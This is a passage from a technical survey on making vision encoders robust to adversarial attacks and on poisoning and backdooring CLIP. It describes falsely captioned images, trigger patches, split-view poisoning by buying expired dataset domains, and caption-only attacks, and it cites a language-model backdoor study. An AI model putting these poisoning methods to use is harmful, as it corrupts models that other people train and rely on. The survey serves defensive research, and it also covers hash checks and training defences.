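$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

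The maximization is the attack, which searches within the perturbation budget ε for the change δ that raises the classification loss most. The minimization is the training, which lowers the loss on the changed images. Both need the label *y*, because the loss compares the model's prediction with it.

### Attacking the match between two views

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used SimCLR's positive pairs in place of the label. Their method, RoCL, solves

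$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\ t'(x),\ \text{negatives}\big)$$

where *t*(*x*) and *t*′(*x*) are two views of the same photograph.

Each RoCL training step begins as in SimCLR, with two random views of every photograph in the batch. RoCL uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the change to one view that raises the contrastive loss most. The two views already differ, so this search has a usable gradient from the start. RoCL then adds the attacked view to the positives and updates the encoder and projection head to lower the loss. Each update changes the encoder slightly, so the next batch needs new attacks.

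In the earlier worked example, a view had a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of two negatives, giving a loss of 0.34 at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose the attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.5 and raises the similarity to one negative to 0.6. The view is now closer to a different photograph than to its own partner, and the loss rises to about 0.98. Training then adjusts the weights so that the same change to the pixels moves the embedding less.

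The attack used in training may not need negative examples. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the squared distance between the two views during training, the encoder reached 40.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.3% when they attacked the contrastive loss. Attacking only the cosine similarity between the views gave just 9.3%.

At first, RoCL seemed to come close to supervised adversarial training. With a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it kept 40.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.5% for the supervised version and 0.6% for plain SimCLR. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered RoCL's accuracy only to 39.7%, but AutoAttack later reduced it to between 23% and 26%. Adding PGD steps was therefore a poor check, and much of RoCL's apparent robustness came from PGD missing adversarial perturbations.

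*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) raises the more basic objection that an encoder robust to attacks on the contrastive loss need not be robust to attacks on a later classifier's loss. The contrastive loss measures whether the encoder can tell photographs apart, but a classifier has to distinguish classes.

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. ACL makes four views of each photograph, two clean and two attacked, and adds the contrastive loss for the clean pair to that for the attacked pair. The clean pair is meant to preserve accuracy on clean images, since training only on attacked pairs would fit the encoder to the worst case every time.

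ACL also keeps two sets of batch normalisation settings, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other weights. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread, which differ between clean and attacked images, so a single set fits neither well. After training, Jiang and colleagues kept the set for attacked images.

ACL's encoder was especially useful when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with labels for 1% of the training images and guessed labels for the rest. It reached 75.7% accuracy on clean images and 50.7% under PGD attacks, compared with 41.9% and 30.5% for an earlier method that also combined labelled and unlabelled images but did not use this pre-training.

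### Why strong image changes get in the way

ACL still trailed supervised adversarial training by almost nine points under AutoAttack. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, traced much of this gap to the random cropping and recolouring that SimCLR relies on.

Contrastive learning needs strong alterations. The loss has no term that directly pulls photographs of two different dogs together, but a tight crop of one dog's fur can look much like a tight crop of the other's. Pulling each crop towards the rest of its own photograph therefore indirectly brings the representations of the two dogs closer. With weak alterations, crops from different photographs rarely look this similar, and the encoder learns much less about classes.

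The same alterations harm adversarial training in two ways. First, adversarial training makes the encoder robust around its training images, which are small, oddly coloured crops, while the test images are whole photographs. By a statistical measure of distance between sets of images, the altered CIFAR-10 training images were about six times as far from the test images as those used in supervised adversarial training.

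The second problem is that images of different classes can become identical. With the mild alterations used in supervised training, any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 cannot make two such images identical, even by altering both, so a perfectly robust classifier of the training images is possible. Tight cropping reduces the smallest distance between classes almost to zero. For example, a black corner cropped from a cat photograph can be identical to one cropped from a lorry photograph, and no encoder can separate them.

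Luo and colleagues tried alterations of intermediate strength, but the best gave only 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.2% for the supervised network. When Kim and colleagues added RoCL's alterations to TRADES, a supervised form of adversarial training, its accuracy under PGD fell from 48.0% to 42.7%, which suggests that the conflict isn't specific to contrastive learning.

### DeACL: learn first, then make robust

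One way around the conflict is to separate the two jobs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder with strong alterations. They then freeze it and train a second encoder to reproduce its embeddings, this time with attacks and only mild alterations. If *f*₀ is the frozen encoder and *f* the new one, the second stage of this method, DeACL, minimises

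$$d\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big) + 2\, d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

where *d* is a distance based on cosine similarity. The first term makes the new encoder agree with the old one on clean images. The second keeps the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image close to its embedding of the clean one. The attack chooses δ to move *f*(*x* + δ) as far as possible from *f*₀(*x*), so the old embedding plays the part of the missing label. The old encoder can be completely fragile, because it only ever processes clean images.

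Strong alterations and attacks combine badly in DeACL's second stage. With mild alterations, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.3%. With strong alterations on the attacked images only, it fell to 7.6%, although accuracy on clean images stayed at 79.9%. Adding negative pairs to the second stage also lowered accuracy under attack, to 34.2%. The fixed targets already differ from one another, so the second stage doesn't need negatives to prevent collapse.

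DeACL also trains much faster. Suppose self-supervised learning needs 10 times as many passes through the data as supervised learning, and generating attacks makes each pass take 7 times as long. Doing self-supervised learning and adversarial training at once then takes 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, while doing them one after the other, as DeACL does, takes about 17 times as long. Zhang and colleagues report training times on one graphics processor of 0.45 days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 3.18 for RoCL.

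The choice of first encoder also affects how robust the second one is. Of the five tested, the contrastive encoders, MoCoV2 and SimCLR, led to the most robust second encoders, which scored 46.3% and 45.3% under AutoAttack. Barlow Twins led to the least robust, at 41.3%. An encoder trained with negatives can therefore be a good teacher even if it is easy to fool itself, as Gupta and colleagues found for SimCLR.

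### DynACL: weaken the changes over time

Luo and colleagues kept training in a single stage but varied the strength of the alterations. In their method, DynACL, the strength at epoch *t* is

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}$$

where *T* is the total number of epochs and *K* is the number between changes. With 1,000 epochs and *K* = 50, the strength starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. At strength 1, a crop can be as small as 10% of the image. At 0.5 it covers at least 55%, and at 0 it covers the whole image. The encoder thus learns to group similar images early in training and becomes robust on nearly natural images later.

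DynACL also shifts weight from clean pairs to attacked pairs during training. The two start with equal weight, and by the end the attacked pairs count almost five times as much as the clean ones.

An extended version, DynACL++, adds a final stage that clusters the clean images' embeddings, treats each cluster as a class, and runs supervised adversarial training on these labels for a few epochs. This trains the encoder to distinguish groups of images rather than individual images, which is closer to what a classifier does.

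The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack. For the label-free methods, a linear classifier trained on clean images sits on top of the frozen encoder.

| Training | Luo and colleagues: clean / attacked | Zhang and colleagues: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.4% / 46.2% | – |
| RoCL | 77.9% / 26.1% | 79.9% / 23.4% |
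| ACL | 79.3% / 37.6% | 77.9% / 39.1% |
| DeACL | – | 80.2% / 45.3% |
| DynACL | 77.4% / 45.0% | – |
| DynACL++ | 79.8% / 46.5% | – |

The two studies' results for RoCL and ACL differ by one to three points, so the gaps between DeACL, DynACL and DynACL++ are too small to rank them.

Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first label-free method to outperform its supervised counterpart. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.2 points more accurate under attack but 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it is less accurate than the supervised method both under attack (20.1% compared with 23.3%) and on clean images (52.3% compared with 59.0%). On STL-10, its accuracy under attack is 47.2%, compared with 29.2% for the supervised method. A label-free method should have an advantage on STL-10, which has many unlabelled images and few labelled ones. In 2025, Çağatan and colleagues still judged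 that self-supervised adversarial training does not match supervised training, and the CIFAR-100 results support that judgment better than the CIFAR-10 results do.

Label-free pre-training can still help developers who have labels. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on attacked, labelled CIFAR-10 images. Networks that started from DynACL reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.8% on clean images, compared with 49.0% and 80.2% for the supervised baseline.

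### The price in clean accuracy

Robust encoders are less accurate on unmodified images. Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.3% for SimCLR and 83.7% for RoCL. Adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of supervised models, from 92.8% to 81.6%. Part of this loss is probably unavoidable. An encoder that must give nearly the same embedding to every image within eight pixel steps cannot rely on details fainter than that, even when they would help tell a cat from a dog.

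The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the method and its settings. TRADES was more robust under PGD than ordinary supervised adversarial training (48.0% against 44.5%) but less accurate on clean images (77.0% against 81.6%). Such differences make a robustness figure hard to interpret on its own. But a more robust method isn't always less accurate. In the same test, DeACL was much more robust than RoCL and ACL and slightly more accurate on clean images.

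### What replaced these methods

RoCL, ACL, DeACL and DynACL are now mostly of historical interest as complete recipes, but later methods reuse their ideas. *ProFeAT* (2024) keeps DeACL's teacher and robust student, and reports significant gains over DeACL, especially for larger models. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses fewer training epochs by taking many crops of each image. It combines this with "free" adversarial training, which uses one gradient computation both to improve the attack and to update the weights.

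More significantly, researchers now often start from an encoder that has already been trained. Adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of compute even for small images, and far more for a training set as large as CLIP's. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied DeACL's second stage to trained DINO encoders, which made them more robust but somewhat reduced their clean performance on segmentation and depth estimation. Efforts to repair CLIP also start from the trained encoder.

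### TeCoA and FARE: two ways to repair CLIP

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains CLIP on attacks against its zero-shot classification. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025), TeCoA starts from labelled images, usually ImageNet, and writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. The attack alters an image so that it matches the correct sentence less closely than the others. Training then adjusts the image encoder to restore the match, while the text encoder stays fixed.

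This is supervised adversarial training with sentences as labels. It makes CLIP more robust on datasets that the fine-tuning did not include, but also ties the encoder to ImageNet's classes.

FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), removes the labels. If *f*₀ is the original CLIP image encoder, which stays frozen, FARE trains a copy *f* with weights θ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

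The attack moves the image's embedding as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training moves it back. The formula contains no class, caption or text encoder, because the original encoder computes the target from the image alone. The attack is essentially the embedding attack of Kowalczuk and colleagues. It also needs a random start, at least before the first update, when the encoder being trained is still identical to the original.

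FARE needs only one term because leaving the image unchanged is one of the attacker's options. Suppose training brings the largest distance for some image down to *r*. Then the clean image's embedding has also moved by at most *r* from its original position, and the embeddings of the clean and attacked images are at most 2*r* apart. For a linear classifier with weight matrix *W*, the attack can therefore change the outputs by no more than

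$$\|W\big(f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_\theta(x)\big)\|_2 \le 2r\,\|W\|$$

where ‖*W*‖ is the most that *W* can stretch any vector. This holds for every linear classifier, including ones that nobody has trained yet, and it partly answers the objection that label-free robustness may not carry over to later tasks. The bound is only useful if *r* is small compared with the distance to the class boundary, and in practice PGD only estimates *r*, so it gives no guarantee.

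TeCoA restricts the embedding less than FARE does. Suppose two class sentences have embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An image at (0.8, 0.1, 0.59) has the same similarities to both sentences as one at (0.8, 0.1, −0.59), so TeCoA's loss is the same for both images. The third coordinate might encode whether the photograph shows snow or sand, which is irrelevant to ImageNet's class names but may matter for another task. FARE's loss for moving from one point to the other is the squared distance between them, about 1.39.

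Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with each method, including their own, QT-AFT, and measured accuracy on clean images. The last column shows average accuracy across 16 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | Cars | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 75.2% | 19.5% | 12.6% | 43.3% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 64.5% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 50.3% |
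| QT-AFT | 51.9% | 70.9% | 30.6% | 40.1% | 51.6% |

TeCoA does best on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, whose classes are broad, such as "dog" and "ship". It does much worse on car models and flower species, as one would expect if it discards details that ImageNet's labels don't require.

Under AutoAttack at 4/255, TeCoA kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 21.8% on the other datasets, about half its clean accuracy in both cases. On cars, it kept only 2.6%.

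Variants of TeCoA balance clean accuracy and robustness differently. TGA-ZSR, which adds guidance about which parts of an image the text refers to, had 77.0% accuracy on clean food photographs, compared with 20.9% for TeCoA. Under attack, their accuracies fell to 5.0% and 6.0%, respectively. TGA-ZSR's averages may be unreliable, because its clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, was 0.2%. Guessing would give about 10%, so something probably went wrong in that measurement.

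### Captions and descriptions instead of class names

Several newer methods use text in the attack again, but with more content than a class name. Waseda and colleagues argue that FARE prepares CLIP for the wrong attacker, since a real one would use text to choose a harmful direction. They measured the similarity between an image's embedding and that of a detailed caption of the image. The average was 0.313 for clean images, 0.203 after TeCoA's attack, 0.157 after FARE's, and 0.091 after an attack on both the image's original embedding and its caption.

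QT-AFT trains on the combined attack, using captions that another model wrote. It had the highest robust accuracy on 12 of the 16 datasets and the highest average. Its advantage over FARE on clean images was only 1.3 points, and it did worse than FARE on flowers. Generating a caption for every training image also adds work.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found a related weakness in attacks based on one sentence. They altered images of six animal classes to reduce their similarity to "A photo of a" plus the class name, and every attack succeeded by that measure. But much of the attack had exploited the wording of the template. Only 64.8% of the same images had become less similar to richer descriptions of the animals, and the share was 28.6% when they compared parts of each image with those descriptions.

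SAFT attacks an image's average similarity to several descriptions of each class. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter removes those that stray too far from the class, such as "a dog with wings". SAFT improved average robust accuracy by at least 3.85% over earlier methods across 15 datasets outside the fine-tuning data, and had the second-highest accuracy on clean images.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) depart further from TeCoA in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They argue that ImageNet and a classification loss both poorly match how CLIP was trained. Their method, AdvFLYP, finetunes CLIP on one million image-caption pairs from the web with its original contrastive loss. The attack alters all images in a batch together to make them harder to match with their own captions, and training restores the matches. The objective is close to RoCL's, with a caption in place of the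 second view.

Web captions are often unreliable, so an attack based on them can push an embedding in an unhelpful direction. Xing and colleagues counter this with two penalties. The first keeps an attacked image's embedding close to the clean image's embedding and to the one the original CLIP gives the attacked image, which mainly helps clean accuracy. The second does the same for the probabilities of matching each caption and mainly helps robustness. They report better results than earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 datasets, and further gains with more web data.

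SAFT and AdvFLYP both use more varied text than TeCoA, but their headline gains were measured on different collections of datasets, so they don't show which of the two is better. Neither replaces FARE for someone who has only images.

### Protecting the text encoder

All of these methods leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged, although an attacker can also change the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts FARE to sentences with a method called LEAF, which trains the text encoder to give a slightly misspelt sentence the embedding that the original encoder gives the correct one. The budget is the number of characters the attacker can insert, delete or replace, usually one.

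LEAF searches for a harmful misspelling. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. In a test with a small CLIP model, attacking 128 sentences this way took about 3 seconds, compared with 118 for a more thorough search. Training with the two methods gave almost equal accuracy under attack, 59.8% and 60.2%.

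On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% when one character was changed. Training on random misspellings, without any search, gave about half of that improvement.

Training on misspellings requires a rule against creating new English words. Changing a single letter can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that gives both words the same embedding can't distinguish them. This affects image classification because CLIP compares images with the embeddings of class sentences. Training without the rule lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it caused only a small loss.

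Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined LEAF with an image encoder trained by FARE. Only models with both robust encoders resisted attacks on both images and text.

### Robustness inside larger systems

Many vision-language models pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model that has learned to interpret it. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, replacing that encoder with one trained by TeCoA degrades the vision-language model. A FARE encoder can replace it with little loss on clean images and makes the system more robust, without retraining the language model. This fits the two formulas, since FARE explicitly keeps embeddings close to those the language model learned to interpret and TeCoA does not. LEAF provides a similar replacement for systems that generate images from text, and it improved image quality when the prompt contained misspellings.

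This protection covers small changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained and tested their image encoders at 2/255, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Waseda and colleagues tested at 4/255, and Xing and colleagues give 1/255 as an example of a typical budget. Many of the attacks on CLIP and DINO encoders described earlier used 8/255, and a CLIP encoder that withstands 2/255 may still fail at that size. DeACL's near-failure when Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the task output directly is a reason to test the complete system as well as the encoder.

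## Poisoning CLIP with a handful of captioned images

An attacker can poison an encoder's training data instead of altering its inputs after training. With CLIP, they can do this by adding images with false captions. Carlini and Terzis were the first to study such attacks on CLIP-style models, and they sometimes needed only three falsely captioned images among three million image-caption pairs.

### Many captions for one photograph

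Suppose an attacker wants CLIP to classify one photograph of a cat as a basketball. Carlini and Terzis add several copies of the photograph to the training data, each with a different caption about basketball. Training then pulls the embeddings of the photograph and the captions together. If the photograph's embedding ends up near those of the basketball captions, it will also be close to the embedding of the sentence a user later writes for that class.

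However, training can bring a pair together by moving the photograph's embedding, the caption's embedding, or both. If *f* is the image encoder and *g* the text encoder, the loss for a photograph *x*′ and a caption *c* falls whenever *f*(*x*′) and *g*(*c*) become more similar. The attack fails if only the caption's embedding moves, because the photograph's embedding then stays among those of cat photographs.

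When the captions vary, it is easier for training to move the photograph's embedding than the captions' embeddings. For example, if two captions have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and the photograph's embedding is (−1, 0), its similarity to each caption is −0.8. Moving the photograph's embedding to (1, 0) raises both similarities to 0.8. If it stayed in place, the text encoder would have to move both caption embeddings, or all 50 if there were 50 captions. Captions copied from the training data also belong to real basketball photographs, so moving their embeddings would probably raise the loss on those pairs.

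Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, tested which encoder the attack poisons. They reproduced its backdoor version on a CLIP vision transformer, then replaced each encoder in turn with a clean one. The attack succeeded on 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but on 9.9%, about chance for ten classes, with a clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder.

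The captions are easy to get. Carlini and Terzis searched the training data for every caption containing the target word. Some were poor, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home, but most were good enough. An attacker can also use the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification. A filter that removes exact duplicates doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can make each copy of the photograph different by adding a little random noise.

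### Three images in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on two datasets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). For each attack, they picked a random photograph and a random ImageNet class, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Attacks on different photographs can share one model, so 32 models were enough for the whole experiment.

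With three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, zero-shot classification put the photograph in the attacker's class 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on other images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

On YFCC, attacks with 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. They used five times as many pairs as the attacks on the smaller dataset and succeeded half as often, so the comparison only weakly supports Carlini and Terzis's conclusion that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison. If each rate comes from about 32 outcomes, the standard errors are roughly nine and seven percentage points, so chance could explain part of the difference.

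### One trigger for every image

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the same trigger to many different photographs and gives them all captions about the target class. The photographs have little in common except the trigger, so the image encoder learns to place any image with the trigger near those captions. Carlini and Terzis used a 16×16-pixel checkerboard on 224×224-pixel images, covering about 0.5% of the area.

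Each model could hold only one backdoor in this experiment, so they trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, the backdoor succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification.

It also changed how images relate to each other. Two random images without the trigger had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two images with it had 0.78. Carlini and Terzis turned this difference into a cheaper measure of the attack, the backdoor z-score:

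$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with trigger} - \text{mean similarity without}}{\text{standard deviation without}}$$

The paper's printed definition divides by the variance, but the paper reports scores in standard deviations. The similarities of 0.78 and 0.1 give a score of about five. The score varies less from model to model than the success rate does, so eight models per setting were enough for further tests.

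The best position for the trigger depended on how many images the attacker could poison. With 75 images, always putting it in the top left corner gave a score of 2.5, while random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 images, random positions worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. A 2-by-2 trigger failed, a 4-by-4 one began to work and a 16-by-16 one worked much better, but larger triggers brought no clear gain.

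Larger models were easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. Models with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, while those with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. This suggests greater capacity helps a model learn the rare pattern, but 30 million parameters is small by current standards.

### Counts and percentages

Researchers usually measure a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data it poisons, and by that measure CLIP seems far more fragile than supervised models. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that supervised backdoors usually require poisoning 1–10% of the data, compared with 0.01% for CLIP.

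Part of that gap probably comes from dataset size. In a supervised dataset of 50,000 images, 1% is 500 images, which is not far from the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. When they shrank their dataset from 3 million pairs to 50,000, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well at every size, although their share rose from 0.01% to 0.6%. The number needed still depends somewhat on dataset size. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack was strong up to about a million clean pairs and weaker at two and three million.

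Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could make language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Both studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, so a larger dataset gives less protection than one would expect from the lower percentage.

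### Why a linear probe can escape the backdoor

In the attack on one photograph, a linear probe was vulnerable whenever zero-shot classification was. With the backdoor, zero-shot classification could be vulnerable while a linear probe on the same encoder was not. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why.

One possible explanation is that the two classifiers use different parts of the embedding. The poisoned captions pulled triggered images towards sentences about the target class, which directly affects zero-shot classification. A linear probe may instead rely on features that the poisoning hardly changed.

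Suppose the sentences for "basketball" and "dog" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Real basketball photographs have embeddings near (0.5, 0.1, 0.8), and dog photographs near (0.1, 0.5, −0.8). The trigger moves one dog photograph's embedding to (0.6, 0.4, −0.8). The third number has no effect on zero-shot classification here, so the photograph is labeled "basketball", by 0.6 to 0.4. A probe that assigns each image to the nearer of the two photograph averages labels it "dog", because its third number matches the dog photographs.

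Developers can't rely on this protection. In the reproduction by Xiang and colleagues, classifiers trained on the poisoned encoder's image embeddings chose the attacker's class almost every time. Their backdoor was also much stronger in zero-shot classification than the original one, so it may have moved the embeddings far enough to cross a probe's decision boundaries too. But when they used the same poisoned model to match images with text queries, the attack succeeded in only 0.01% of cases. A success rate therefore describes the risk from a poisoned model only for the use in which it was measured.

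### Buying a way into the training data

Carlini and Terzis added the poisoned pairs to their own copies of the datasets, but a real attacker would have to get them into someone else's copy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found a cheap way to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images, perhaps years later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner of a domain can serve any image at the listed addresses on that domain, and the user's software stores it with the old caption. The study calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different images at the same address.

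In 2023, domains covering at least 0.01% (roughly 40,000) of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, cost no more than $60 a year. Huang and colleagues put the price at $10, but the study they cite reports $60. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains covering 0.1% of its images were for sale for less than $1,000 in total.

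An attacker who buys domains can replace the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still works under this restriction. They looked for captions in LAION-400M that already mentioned the target class and belonged to images on domains they could buy. In a private copy, they replaced 1,000 of these images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP vision transformer on the result. The attack made the model misclassify the chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen image in more than 90% of cases. The 60% figure is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten target classes, but the result shows that the attack can work on a dataset as large as the one OpenAI used for CLIP.

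People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the data, such as a domain with a new owner and changed images. In Conceptual Captions they found one such domain, but it belonged to a reseller who showed advertisements. They found no evidence of an attack on LAION-400M either.

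The main countermeasure is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image. The user's software recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, began publishing these hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they logged.

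Strict hash checking removes a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would lose about three fifths of the available images. A perceptual hash would tolerate resizing, but an attacker could forge a match, as the attacks on NeuralHash showed. Hashes also can't detect images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first collected them.

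Dataset creators continued to publish lists of image addresses. Three datasets that appeared in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper, had no image hashes. *BadCLIP++* (February 2026) still described poisoning public image-text collections as a realistic attack, because maintainers can't clean them thoroughly. Researchers consider the attack plausible, but this isn't evidence that anyone has carried it out.

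### Poisoning through captions alone

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the images untouched and improves the captions. The attack can target one chosen photograph, as Carlini and Terzis did, or plant a trigger in text. To plant a text trigger, the attacker pairs photographs of the target class, such as boats, with captions about other things, each ending in the trigger. A search query that contains the trigger should then return boats, whatever else it describes.

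Yao and colleagues argue that ordinary captions make poor poison because they also describe the background. The caption about a hoop on a rural home mentions basketball, but most of its words point elsewhere. ToxicTextCLIP therefore tries deleting up to a fixed number of words from each caption, to find the remainder *s* that best describes the background. It picks the remainder with the highest value of

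$$\mathrm{sim}\big(g(s), f(x)\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(g(s), Z\big)$$

where *x* is the caption's own image and *Z* is the average embedding of many template sentences for the class. A high value means that the remaining words fit the picture but say little about the class. ToxicTextCLIP then ranks the full captions by how close their backgrounds are to the class anyway. "On the court during the playoffs" would do better than "on the side of a rural home".

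Many classes have too few captions for this. In a collection of a million, more than half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30. A second network therefore writes new captions from the embedding of a good caption and its image, and a filter keeps those whose wording differs most. The attacker uses a public CLIP model for all of these steps and needs no access to the victim's model.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions or YFCC. They gave each of 24 chosen photographs 35 false captions. The models trained on Conceptual Captions classified 95.8% of these photographs as the attacker intended, compared with 62.5% for an earlier caption-swapping method. For the trigger word "zx", they used 20 boat photographs with five captions each. A boat came first for 92.7% of queries containing "zx", compared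 with 72.1% when the captions were random and 0.4% with no attack.

The trigger attack worked much less well when Xiang and colleagues reproduced ToxicTextCLIP on a vision transformer that started from OpenAI's trained weights. After trying a range of settings, they got the target into the top five results only 21.5% of the time by the attack's own test, compared with 98.9% for the trigger word in the original study. In ordinary text search with the poisoned model, adding the trigger to a query made the target less likely to come first. The starting weights may explain much of the difference, since OpenAI's model had already learned from 400 million pairs, while the models attacked in the original study started from random weights. If so, the attack is a greater threat to people who train CLIP from scratch than to those who continue training an existing model.

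Xiang and colleagues leave larger CLIP models to future work, so the evidence that larger models learn a backdoor more easily still comes from the small models of 2021.

### Defences during training and fine-tuning

A developer can try to keep the poison from taking effect during training. RoCLIP (Yang et al., 2023) keeps a pool of caption embeddings and trains each image to match the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A cat photograph with a false caption about basketball would then usually be matched with a caption about cats. This can only help while the photograph's embedding is still near the embeddings for cats. Once it has moved near those for basketball, the most similar caption in the pool may also be about basketball.

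SafeCLIP, by an overlapping group (2024), trains in three stages. According to Yao and colleagues, it first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone, so that false pairs can't influence the early embeddings. It then trains on image-caption pairs, and finally uses a statistical model to separate pairs that seem safe from those that seem malicious. The early protection helps because poisoning can work fast. In undefended training, half of ToxicTextCLIP's attacks on single photographs had succeeded after two passes through the data.

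CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues (2023), repairs a model after training. It fine-tunes the image encoder and the text encoder separately on clean data to break the link between the trigger and the target. The developer needs data they can trust. Yao and colleagues used 100,000 clean pairs.

The table gives results on Conceptual Captions for all three defences against ToxicTextCLIP and simpler versions of the same attacks. For attacks on single photographs, it shows how often the model chose the attacker's class, and for triggers in text, how often an image of the target class ranked first.

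| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, earlier method | 62.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 45.8% |
| One photograph, ToxicTextCLIP | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| Trigger word, random captions | 72.1% | 37.9% | 13.6% | 66.7% |
| Trigger word, ToxicTextCLIP | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% | 90.7% |
| Trigger sentence, random captions | 64.4% | 57.8% | 20.2% | 56.3% |
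| Trigger sentence, ToxicTextCLIP | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 86.6% |

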